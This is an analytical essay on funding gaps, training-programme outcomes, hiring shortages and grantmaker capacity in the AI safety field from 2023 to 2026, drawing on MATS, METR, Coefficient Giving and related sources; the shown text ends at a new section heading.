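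Todd guessed that many organisations in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that these organisations had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in its latest round. If so, a donor willing to support them could do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as one who added to Good Ventures' existing grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, but Todd thought this still left gaps.

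Todd gave examples. SecureBio, which works on biological risks including those from AI, had received $250,000 for its main organisation, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. Non-Trivial, which runs programmes for high-school students, was $1 million short. MATS (formerly SERI MATS) could use money for more fellows, though he expected each additional fellow to add less. The estimates are one well-informed person's judgement about a single funding round, and Todd said he was not making a blanket recommendation. But he named organisations and amounts, so a donor could check whether the gaps were real.

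A general shortage of money should raise the bar for everyone. Todd described groups that faced a higher bar than comparable groups Good Ventures still supported, which suggests that a particular donor had left gaps. The evidence for a general shortage comes from 2023, when Open Philanthropy raised its bar for all its longtermist work and the LTFF raised its threshold for every applicant. But Open Philanthropy had chosen the spending rate that determined its bar, and it had changed the terms of its support for the LTFF. When one donor provides over half the money, its decisions can produce something close to a general shortage even while it has plenty left to spend.

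Todd also argued that donors could do somewhat better than Good Ventures just by giving its grantees a second source of income, since some of them got 80 per cent of their money from Good Ventures. He said small donors could also act as "angel donors" for new groups needing less than $250,000, which Open Philanthropy's busy staff might miss, and then refer the successful ones to Open Philanthropy.

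Todd expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which he saw as a reason to give at once. Open Philanthropy had begun looking for such donors itself. According to its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, it had started advising other funders on a large scale because Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders needed to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. The LTFF's tone had also changed by February 2025, when its *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* urged people to send in proposals. Its writer thought there had never been a better time to work on AI safety, partly because there were "funders willing to pay for projects".

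## 2023 to 2026: many trainees and unfilled senior posts

While the Long-Term Future Fund was appealing for money to support people who had just finished MATS, the programme kept growing. Its first five rounds, which began in early 2022, had 213 fellows in total according to Longterm Wiki, or about 43 per round. In summer 2025 MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. By 2026 it was one of more than a dozen programmes preparing newcomers for AI safety, and their graduates were competing for a limited number of junior posts, while employers complained that they couldn't find senior researchers or managers.

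Open Philanthropy funded related work before MATS existed. Its *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records a December 2019 grant of $250,000 to Stanford University for student education about global catastrophic risks, built around a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". Open Philanthropy supported MATS in November 2021, when the programme was a collaboration between the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and a Berkeley nonprofit. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists three more grants, totalling $1,008,127, for the second cohort.

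A large cohort now costs several times that. According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), MATS's winter 2027 round offers each fellow $1,250 a week for 12 weeks, plus $2,000 a week for computing. That comes to $39,000 per fellow, or $3.9 million for a cohort of 100, before housing, meals and staff.

### What became of the trainees

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of the people who took part before 2025 work in AI safety. Longterm Wiki reports almost the same result from an earlier survey, in which 78 per cent of 72 alumni from the first four cohorts were working on alignment research. But Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, puts the response rate of MATS's alumni survey at 46 per cent. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the true figure would be 36 per cent, and if they had all stayed it would be 90 per cent. People who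 have left the field seem less likely to answer a survey from their old programme, so 78 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

Chris Clay avoided this problem by looking people up instead of asking them. He reviewed 647 profiles of alumni and current participants from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and also concluded that about 80 per cent worked in AI safety. He worked quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and no formal definition of working in the field. He advised treating the result as a rough guide. About 11 per cent had gone on to another fellowship, and counting them as employed would inflate the figure. About 30 people worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Still, two different methods gave similar answers, which makes it unlikely that most alumni leave the field.

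It is much harder to tell how many of them would have entered the field anyway. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) explains that the necessary skills usually take years to develop. The programme's research phase then lasted 10 weeks, so much depended on selecting the right people, and MATS found it more reliable to choose applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". Such people have a good chance of finding work in AI safety without help. Thomas-Walters also notes that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suggests that the programme may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of its training.

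Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to speed up people's careers. In the alumni survey, 10 per cent said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14 per cent by one to six months. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, said Apollo would not exist without MATS. One new organisation can employ many people, so an average over individual careers could leave out much of a programme's value. But these are participants' own accounts, and grateful participants may overestimate the programme's effect.

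Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Some of the most impressive figures appear only in appeals for applicants or donations.

| Programme | Reported outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
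| MATS | 78% of survey respondents working on alignment | Fewer than half of alumni replied |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to AI safety or security work | Appears only in recruitment posts |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni, or 58 of 83 | Appears only in a donation appeal |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | No definition, total or method |

Even a good study of the trainees would not show how many of them took posts that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this, which would require asking employers. If junior researchers are already plentiful, trainees probably often displace applicants who are just as good.

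The easiest improvement would be to compare fellows who were narrowly accepted with applicants who were narrowly rejected. Programmes already score their applicants, and much of what happened to them later is public. The cohorts are small, so several programmes would probably have to pool their data. Kidd objected to a different proposal, choosing randomly among the best applicants, because he thought that advanced AI was only a few years away and that even slightly worse selection could be harmful. His objection doesn't apply to this comparison, because it would use selection decisions that programmes have already made.

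### More fellows than the field has staff

In a spring 2026 review of hiring needs cited by Thomas-Walters, Weronika Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year. McAleese had counted about 1,100 full-time staff in the field the previous September. His figures imply that the field had grown by about 40 per cent a year since 2022. At that rate it would add about 440 posts over the next year, roughly one for every five fellows.

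This comparison is crude because McAleese's count is probably too low, people who leave create further openings, and some fellows attend two programmes or already have a job to return to. But the field would need about four times the estimated number of openings for 80 per cent of the 2026 fellows to find work in AI safety. The 80 per cent figures describe people who trained when the programmes were smaller, so they are a poor guide to the prospects of someone finishing in 2026.

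Fellowships are difficult to get into. Żurek found that many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Larkin cites rates of 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes and nearer 20 per cent for part-time remote ones. The Anthropic Fellows Program took about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants. These rates understate a person's chance of getting a place somewhere, because one person can apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of five programmes would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one offer.

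Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. A programme might do this because few applicants meet its standard, because mentors don't want the ones who do, or because it fails to recognise good candidates. Programmes receive thousands of applications and have little time for each, and Żurek notes that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

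There is some direct evidence that promise is hard to judge. LawrenceC, a researcher whom Thomas-Walters cites, collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings moved considerably, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had initially rated the two who did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average". One person's ratings are not conclusive, but they suggest that a programme accepting 3 per cent of applicants will miss many good ones.

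### What employers asked for

In early 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, to learn which kinds of researcher to train. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 30 minutes to two hours. MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors develop new research agendas by linking theory to experiments, Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and Amplifiers know enough about research to manage people and projects well.

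| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Group size explains much of this pattern. A small group usually forms around one founder's ideas, and the founder wants people to test them and can manage a few staff alone. Small groups were also generally short of money. At about 20 staff, the founder can no longer manage everyone, and the group needs managers. MATS had started the study to check the common claim that AI safety lacked research leaders, and found the claim only partly right. It applied mainly to medium-sized groups, which often needed a people manager more than another person with ideas.

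A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, disagreed with part of the table, saying that management was the most important role the team was hiring for and that the shortage of managers was likely to limit its growth. One of the authors replied that the two findings were compatible, because each manager allows a team to take on 5 to 10 Iterators. A team can therefore need a manager most urgently and still need more Iterators than managers overall. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

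A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Founders create jobs for others, but existing employers don't advertise for founders, so interviews with employers will tend to understate any shortage of them. MATS agreed that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

By the end of 2025, employers were putting more emphasis on seniority. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders for MATS and found that technical organisations lacked experienced people to supervise newcomers. These organisations wanted staff who could choose their own research questions and contribute almost immediately. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reached a similar conclusion about research, policy and communications posts.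 Employers did not require years of experience in AI safety, but they wanted people who had done excellent work elsewhere, cared about the risks and could lead projects with little help.

Neither piece of research counted vacancies or measured how long they had stayed open. Teichman called his account a synthesis of impressions. BlueDot's example profiles combine what several employers want, which can make an ordinary vacancy seem to require an exceptional person.

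These training organisations also benefit if donors believe that the field needs more skilled people. MATS's 2025 study ends with an appeal for donations and thanks to Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and some of its interviewees were funders. BlueDot's article ends by recommending BlueDot's 30-hour course. This interest makes the finding about juniors more credible, because an organisation that mostly trains junior researchers gains little by admitting that employers can't absorb them. The finding about senior staff deserves more caution, since it supports new programmes such as MATS's salaried residency, which pays independent researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year.

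The studies are not fully independent of one another. Żurek warned that her review relied heavily on material from Kidd, MATS and a few grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study's predictions had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked.

### How a shortage of supervisors shuts out juniors

Junior researchers need someone senior to help them choose questions, interpret results and abandon projects that are not working. Teichman found that the quality of this help falls if each senior researcher takes on too many people. An organisation with money for ten juniors but enough supervision for three will hire three. To grow faster, it must find more supervisors or choose juniors who need little supervision. Supervisors are scarce, so it chooses more independent juniors and rejects people it would otherwise have been happy to train.

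At a ratio of one manager to 5 to 10 Iterators, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 would need roughly 200 to 500 additional managers if they all wanted research jobs. That is 18 to 45 per cent of the field's workforce in McAleese's count. Even if only half of the fellows wanted such jobs, the field would have to find at least 100 managers in about a year.

The same ratio shows why employers value managers so highly. One MATS author estimated that a manager is responsible for about half of a team's output, and so is worth 2.5 to 5 employees if the organisation couldn't otherwise have hired the team. The figure is much lower if the employer can promote someone from within, as many do.

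Fear of bad hires makes employers still more selective. Suppose a good junior adds $200,000 a year after salary, while a bad one costs $300,000 in senior staff's time and work that others have to redo. The employer then needs to be at least 60 per cent sure that a candidate is good before hiring. If half of the shortlisted candidates are good but interviews can't show which, each hire would lose $50,000 on average, so the employer rejects them all, including the good ones, and leaves the post empty.

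If a trusted colleague who has worked with one of those candidates can raise the estimated odds to 80 per cent, hiring that person is worth $100,000 on average. This helps explain why Teichman's interviewees relied so heavily on recommendations from people they knew. A fellowship gives a mentor about three months to observe someone, which is useful even if the training achieves little. Some employers thought three months was too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of just four weeks, to assess four or five times as many people.

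Longer fellowships would give better information about a few people, while short trials would give a chance to many more candidates who lack the right contacts. The case for short trials looks stronger because early judgements of promise seem unreliable. But someone still has to supervise the trials, so they save senior staff time only if they prevent enough bad hires.

Employers also have little incentive to train junior researchers, because an organisation that spends two years training someone bears most of the cost and may then lose that person to an AI company. This is a good reason for philanthropists to fund training, though it is a stronger reason to help employers supervise staff than to add places on short courses.

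### What AI tools change

Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. AI agents now write whole features of a program, and senior engineers get more out of them than juniors do. An experienced engineer can recognize poorly designed code and ask for something better, while juniors more often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later.

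Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good questions and direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. In 2024 they had mostly wanted Iterators. Anyone who trained to meet that demand may have found it falling soon afterwards, although AI companies were still hiring Iterators in late 2025.

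The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, suggests that coding agents help newcomers by reducing the engineering skill needed for AI research. This is compatible with Teichman's findings. If a physicist with good research ideas can now run experiments without years of programming practice, more people can enter the field, but everyone faces more competition and those whose main strength was programming have less to offer.

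The tools may also make supervision scarcer. A senior researcher deciding whether to take on a junior used to weigh the junior's help against the hours spent supervising. Now the researcher could spend those hours directing several AI agents, so supervising a junior means giving up more work. Unless juniors also become much more productive, employers will hire fewer of them even if budgets grow. If employers stop training juniors altogether, they will have fewer experienced people later. That matters less to someone who expects AI to do most research within five years than to someone who expects it to take twenty.

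### Qualified people whom employers turn away

Since 2019, applicants have been asking how employers can be desperate for people yet reject so many good ones. *New talent is coming to AI safety* renewed the complaint from the hiring side. Applicants can collectively spend thousands of hours on a single vacancy, and employers must then sort through the applications, some written by AI. Choosing the top 1 per cent may suit each employer, but it is a poor way to enlarge a field. The article proposes joint recruitment and shared lists of people who have already passed an assessment.

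The shortage of supervisors is enough to explain why employers reject junior applicants, because an employer can badly need a research manager and still be right to reject fifty graduates. It doesn't explain why employers also turn away experienced people. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* quotes an 80,000 Hours claim that a lack of senior managers and operational leaders was holding back AI safety organisations more than a lack of funding. Its writer called this "an unfortunate but also extremely stupid situation", asked why organisations didn't simply hire experienced managers, and answered that they wanted people who were both experienced and already part of effective altruism, of whom there were very few.

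Employers can reasonably reply that a manager who doesn't understand the work may set the wrong priorities, and that a bad senior hire can do more damage than a bad junior one. Żurek describes a choice between juniors who share the organisation's aims and seniors who may not. Neither reply is very convincing for posts in accounting or law, which require little knowledge of AI, but both are more convincing for someone who will decide which researchers to train or which projects to expand.

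The time an outsider needs to learn the field therefore matters. BlueDot describes lack of context as the biggest barrier for capable outsiders and offers a 30-hour course to supply it. If 30 hours were enough, it would make no sense to leave a senior post empty for a year. Żurek thought that people who build the field need much more, including contacts and a feel for strategy that they can't get from reading. She moved into this work herself through a paid six-month fellowship. Even six months is short compared with the decade or more it takes to become a senior manager, so teaching AI safety to experienced managers ought to relieve the shortage faster than waiting for young researchers to gain experience. MATS's 2024 study and BlueDot's employers both support this approach, since they found that capable people could often come from outside the field.

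### Managers, operations, policy and security

Evidence about other senior posts is thinner and mostly anecdotal. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research management and executive posts among the hardest to fill. Research managers need to understand the work but don't have to be outstanding researchers. Many people who could do the job would rather do research, and training programmes encourage this by selecting mainly for research ability.

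*Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, adds that good managers are hard to identify. Managers can't easily show an employer evidence of good judgement the way researchers can show papers. The best candidates also tend to be further into their careers and have less time for courses and networking. They may therefore look less committed than a student who has spent two years attending AI safety events, even if they would be much better at the job.

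BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* reports that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, but other vacancies often attract only a few. Żurek heard that posts for generalists can receive hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the employer's expectations. The two accounts are consistent if most applicants are unsuitable, but they could also mean that employers ask for too much. Knowing which requirements employers dropped when they filled a post would help to distinguish these explanations, but no record of this seems to exist.

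Training programmes compete for these people as well. MATS's job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* describes a plan to double the organisation's size by filling more than 40 full-time posts within a year. A good operations manager who joins MATS is unavailable to a research group that might have hired MATS graduates. Expanding MATS could still be worthwhile, but estimates of the value of another training place should account for the staff that research groups lose.

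Żurek found no solid evidence that AI safety lacked founders. A shortage is plausible because founders take large risks, and people who devote their careers to reducing risk may dislike taking them. But no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) had published figures on how many promising applicants it turned away or failed to find. If good founders exist and can't get support, the solution is to give them money and advice, because recruiting more founders would only add to the number without support.

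Policy posts have additional obstacles. Teichman's interviewees saw many technically strong candidates who didn't know how government works, and thought direct experience was the only reliable way to learn. He conducted fewer interviews about policy, so these views come from a small group. Żurek points out that policy jobs are often in Washington or Brussels and may require a particular nationality, degree or security clearance. More supervision can't help candidates who lack the required nationality. She was less certain about policy hiring than about any other part of her review.

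Job advertisements provide somewhat better evidence for information security. Żurek cites an analysis that found nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. This measures demand directly, although it doesn't show how hard the posts are to fill. Few AI safety programmes teach these skills. Larkin lists M3, a recent paid fellowship that instead recruits senior security professionals, who already have the scarce experience, and teaches them about AI.

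### METR

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, is the closest example of an organisation that has money but cannot find people to hire. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report from August, it had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said METR could raise enough money to become several times larger but was limited by the supply of people. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage was restricting which questions the team could study, and that he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people.

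This is stronger evidence than a survey answer about what a hire would be worth, because METR is actually offering high pay. METR refuses money from the leading AI companies and their employees, so it could apparently raise enough without some of the richest potential donors. But $503,000 is the top of its range, and the report doesn't include the number of vacancies, how long they had been open or how many good applicants METR rejected.

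Pay may still be part of the explanation. METR's president, Chris Painter, said that its salaries were similar to those at AI companies but came without shares, which can be worth far more than the salary in a fast-growing company. Painter thought that more of these companies' staff might join METR if clear regulation gave its work a firmer role. That implies that some suitable people currently prefer to work elsewhere, so part of METR's difficulty is attracting them.

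METR could offer more cash. Paying each of 35 staff an extra $200,000 would cost $7 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what Manifund expected Coefficient Giving to spend in 2026. Nobody knows whether that would compete with shares in an AI company, or how many extra researchers it would attract. If it attracted only one or two, Barnes would be right that money wasn't the main limit. Anyone METR hired from another safety organisation would leave a gap there, so higher pay would help the field most if it drew people from AI companies' non-safety teams or from elsewhere outside AI safety.

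New laws could increase demand for the same people. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July requiring outside audits of whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A bill in Massachusetts would require independent assessments of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical and governance questions involved.

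Not all auditors would need to be leading researchers, and other industries have trained large numbers of auditors. Nat Purser, whose nonprofit AVERI designs standards for AI audits, thought a concerted effort could solve the staffing problem. Members of Congress Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer were working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there were enough independent auditors.

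## 2025 and 2026: too few grantmakers to spend the money

In a May 2026 post under the username lukeprog, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote that the field needed dozens of new projects, including third-party auditors of AI companies. He said Coefficient Giving had the money for such projects but was short of grantmakers, the staff who find, assess and create grants.

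People in AI safety had been expecting much more money for some time. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), the notes for a conference talk, predicted that shares in Anthropic and OpenAI would soon supply billions of dollars for safety work. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In the years after FTX collapsed, Asya Bergal and Peter Favaloro complained of too few grantmakers, while many applicants blamed a lack of money. By 2026 a lack of money was harder to believe as an explanation, at least in the case of the largest funder.

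### Dollars per grantmaker

Julian Hazell had made a similar case in March 2026, just after leaving Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. He estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on this estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles raised it to between 70 and 90. In his two and a half years in the job, he had regularly seen promising proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them.

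Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI work in 2026. He told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he said, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

Dividing $1 billion by 30 to 60 people gives $17 million to $33 million each. The money is Coefficient Giving's alone, but the headcount covers every funder, so the average must be higher at Coefficient Giving and lower elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career review from August 2026, says a junior grantmaker at another funder probably won't move $30 million a year.

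The average is also a poor guide to workload because a few grants are very large. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The three grants total about $300 million. A grantmaker who investigates one of them moves more money than a colleague who spends the whole year on small grants, even though the colleague's job may well be harder.

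A new grantmaker who moves $30 million adds less than $30 million of value. By Muehlhauser's account, the money would usually have been granted a year later anyway, so the gain is only the value that the delay would have lost. If a grant loses a tenth of its value when it comes a year late, moving $30 million a year sooner is worth $3 million. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world within two or three years might put the loss at half, which makes the gain $15 million. Either figure is many times a salary, so grantmaking at Coefficient Giving easily passes the marginal test for a talent constraint, provided that the recruit has good judgement and would not have done something equally valuable elsewhere.

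Most of this evidence comes from people with ties to one funder, and much of it comes from recruitment appeals. 80,000 Hours reports hearing the same complaint from other major funders, which adds some support, but its review discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the review's author. Hazell also argued that more grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors give more readily when somebody can find and vet projects for them. That is plausible, though he didn't name a donor who was holding back for this reason.

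### Judging applications and creating projects

In passive grantmaking, the applicant brings the idea. The grantmaker asks how much good the project would do if it went well, and whether these people could carry it out. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and to experts with no stake in the decision. The grantmaker may suggest a different budget, offer to fund only part of the plan, or promise more money if the team reaches a milestone. The grantmaker then writes up the case for a senior colleague to approve. After that, the grantmaker and the team might speak every other week or once a year.

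Active grantmaking starts without an applicant. As Muehlhauser describes it, a grantmaker studies an area such as information security, identifies something important that nobody is doing, and outlines an organisation that could do it. The grantmaker then looks for a founder, who usually has a good job already, and helps that person get started. 80,000 Hours mentions a grantmaker who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a company and help run a safety organisation. The researcher agreed, but other candidates refuse, and sometimes the missing work turns out not to matter much.

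The two methods overlap. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The think tank had already considered one, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. A call for proposals on a narrow subject also combines the methods, because the funder chooses the problem and applicants design the projects. Hazell's next employer, Astralis Foundation, ran one in autumn 2026 called *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. It offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe.

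Active grantmaking takes much more staff time per dollar. In the made-up figures below, renewing a grant takes 25 hours. An attempt to create an organisation takes 200 hours and fails half the time, so each success takes 400 hours on average. In the last row, the new organisation later receives another $20 million, which takes a further 200 hours to assess.

| Type of grant | Staff hours per success | Money granted | Money per staff hour |
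|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal for an existing group | 25 | $2.5 million | $100,000 |
| New organisation, first grant only | 400 | $2 million | $5,000 |
| New organisation, including later grants | 600 | $22 million | $37,000 |

A funder with more money than staff time should compare grants by how much good they do per hour of staff time. To match the renewal on this measure, the new organisation would have to do 20 times as much good per dollar on the first grant alone, but only about 2.7 times as much once later grants are included. Active grantmaking therefore makes most sense as a way to create good funding opportunities for later, and it worsens a shortage of grantmakers for the first year or so.

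That complicates Muehlhauser's appeal. He expected most of the extra staff time on his own team to go into strategy and active grantmaking, which move less money per hour than renewals do. His figure of $30 million to $100 million may still be right for the average recruit, especially if some of them launch organisations as large as Resolution. But it doesn't measure the results of the work he most wanted done.

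Coefficient Giving had already given up some passive work by closing its AI governance *Request for Proposals*, which was open to individuals and organisations anywhere in the world until 25 January 2026. Muehlhauser explained that no good applications had arrived to fill some important gaps, and that waiting for them seemed riskier as he came to expect advanced AI sooner. He would have preferred enough staff to keep reviewing open applications while also working to fill those gaps. According to 80,000 Hours, a single call can bring in 500 proposals. Reviewing them for two hours each would take 1,000 hours, enough for five attempts at creating an organisation in the example above. Closing the call most hurts people with good ideas whom Coefficient Giving's staff have never met.

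### If money was idle, why did good groups lack it?

Scott Alexander's question about underfunded groups got more votes than the post itself. He named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as groups that could use another $10 million. Julia Wise pointed out in the same discussion that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year, so the question was why it had not given more.

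Two of the four reasons Muehlhauser gave involved staff time. Staff couldn't recheck every grantee every few months, and some renewals were waiting in a queue. The other two were that a group might want other donors and that its next project might fall below the funding bar. He declined to discuss particular groups and didn't say how common each reason was, so his answer shows that unspent money and underfunded groups can coexist, but not that staff time was the usual cause. The large grants to Redwood and Epoch AI a few months later suggest that some existing grantees could have used much more money. Epoch AI's $68 million is more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four years. But Alexander hadn't named either group, and Coefficient Giving had meanwhile been urging grantees to make bigger plans, so their ability to use more money may have been partly new.

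Alexander's second argument concerned the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits temporary assessors, sometimes including him. They spend a month or two on the applications and direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He reasoned that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and that if grantmaking is too hard to do this way, the fund is probably doing harm and should stop.

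Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving was glad to support many of the fund's grantees, though he knew things that made him doubt some of them. He also thought that nearly all the fund's grants went to people who had applied, whereas his new staff would mostly create projects. This is a good answer to the dilemma, since an outsider with a month to spare can recognise a respected group that needs money but can't design a new one and recruit its founder. It also implies that giving more money to respected groups doesn't have to wait for more full-time grantmakers.

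Another commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. That would deal with a problem 80,000 Hours raises in its career review, which is that other funders may have rejected a neglected project for good reason. If five funders each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad project, and decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 41 per cent. Adding grantmakers who don't share what they know therefore makes both good and bad projects more likely to be funded.

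### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, a donor and forecaster, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Extrapolating from Stephen McAleese's count, he estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers in May 2026. He took a figure of 50 grantmakers from Hazell's range, which gave 28 workers per grantmaker. If the average organisation has about ten staff, he argued, each grantmaker would cover about three organisations, many of them familiar groups whose grants need little more than a look at their plans. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grant.

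A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who posts as cb thought 1,400 was too low but objected mainly to the choice of ratio. cb thought the right comparison was between grantmakers and the people who could be working on AI safety if they were funded. Renewals could also involve helping a grantee hire, advising it on strategy or encouraging it to expand. Abramovitch replied that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, some of the grantmakers would clearly be more useful doing the work themselves, so the ratio must matter to some extent.

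The ratio matters at the extremes, but 28 to 1 isn't extreme enough to show whether there are too few grantmakers. A grantmaker's workload depends on how many decisions they have to make. A group of ten people with a three-year grant may need only one decision in that time, while 500 applicants need 500 decisions and aren't included in McAleese's count. Comparisons with other fields are just as hard to interpret. A commenter called David T thought that AI safety had few grantmakers for its size, but he was comparing it with fields that included space technology, which has 75-page applications, and government schemes with demanding audits.

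Abramovitch's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that if there is plenty of money and too little to spend it on, perhaps grantmakers should leave and start projects. Aaron Scher reached a similar conclusion. He thought AI safety had a lot of money and few strong applicants, which leaves little work for people who only judge applications. Whether the field needs more grantmakers then depends on whether active grantmaking works, and Scher had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in it.

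Muehlhauser had partly anticipated this in a footnote. He agreed that founders were also scarce, but said that grantmakers could find more of them by searching for longer, and that much of their success so far had come from finding people outside their immediate networks. Buhl, who had done some work for an incubator, suspected instead that a capable person may achieve more by founding one organisation than by getting others to found two, because it is hard to pass on a vision and anyone talented enough to carry it out is probably already doing something as good.

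Nobody outside the funders can tell who is right. Hazell thought that many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe. But a funder could publish how many searches a team had begun, how many had produced an organisation and how many hours they took. Those figures would reveal few secrets and would be much better evidence than a handful of success stories. Until a funder publishes them, the case for hiring people to create projects rests mainly on the word of those who do that work.

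### Fifteen hundred applicants

Muehlhauser's teams had extended their application deadline to 24 May because, he wrote, too few people had applied. In June a rejected applicant posted an email from Coefficient Giving that put the number of applications at over 1,500, and took this as proof that the shortage was imaginary. As with Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts, a large pool of applicants may include few suitable ones, but its size makes an appeal for more applications look odd.

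Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient Giving didn't make an offer to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that it often ran out of candidates who met its standard, which it kept high partly because managers had little time. Rahman then suggested hiring more managers. Hazell agreed that senior people were scarcer and thought Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly in the past.

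Funders also have reason to be careful about whom they hire, because a busy manager can't easily check a grantmaker's opinion of a founder, whereas colleagues can check a researcher's work before anyone relies on it. One commenter brought up Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI, which looks "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Even so, 1,500 applications should include some people who could make small grants well, and a trial would reveal more about them than another written test.

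Peter Slattery proposed a similar approach, in which people would begin with very small grants or part-time work and those who did well would get larger budgets. He also suggested recruiting forecasters with proven records and sending applicants who were narrowly rejected to funders where they could gain experience. His plan would create a pipeline for grantmakers, which 80,000 Hours says barely exists. A weakness is that it can take years to see whether a grant succeeded, so early promotions would have to depend on whether experienced grantmakers agreed with a trainee's reasoning.

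Recruiting grantmakers can also take people away from research. Sophie Kim, who was developing a course for grantmakers, thought many researchers would do more good by directing tens of millions of dollars than by writing another paper. This may be true of a typical paper, but a senior researcher who leaves also stops supervising junior ones, and employers already have too few supervisors.

If the expected money never arrived, a grantmaker hired to handle it could have little to do. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. A funder with a few extra staff can adjust to such a fall more easily than an organisation that signs long leases,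 so the risk is only a weak argument against hiring.

### Quicker checks and outside reviewers

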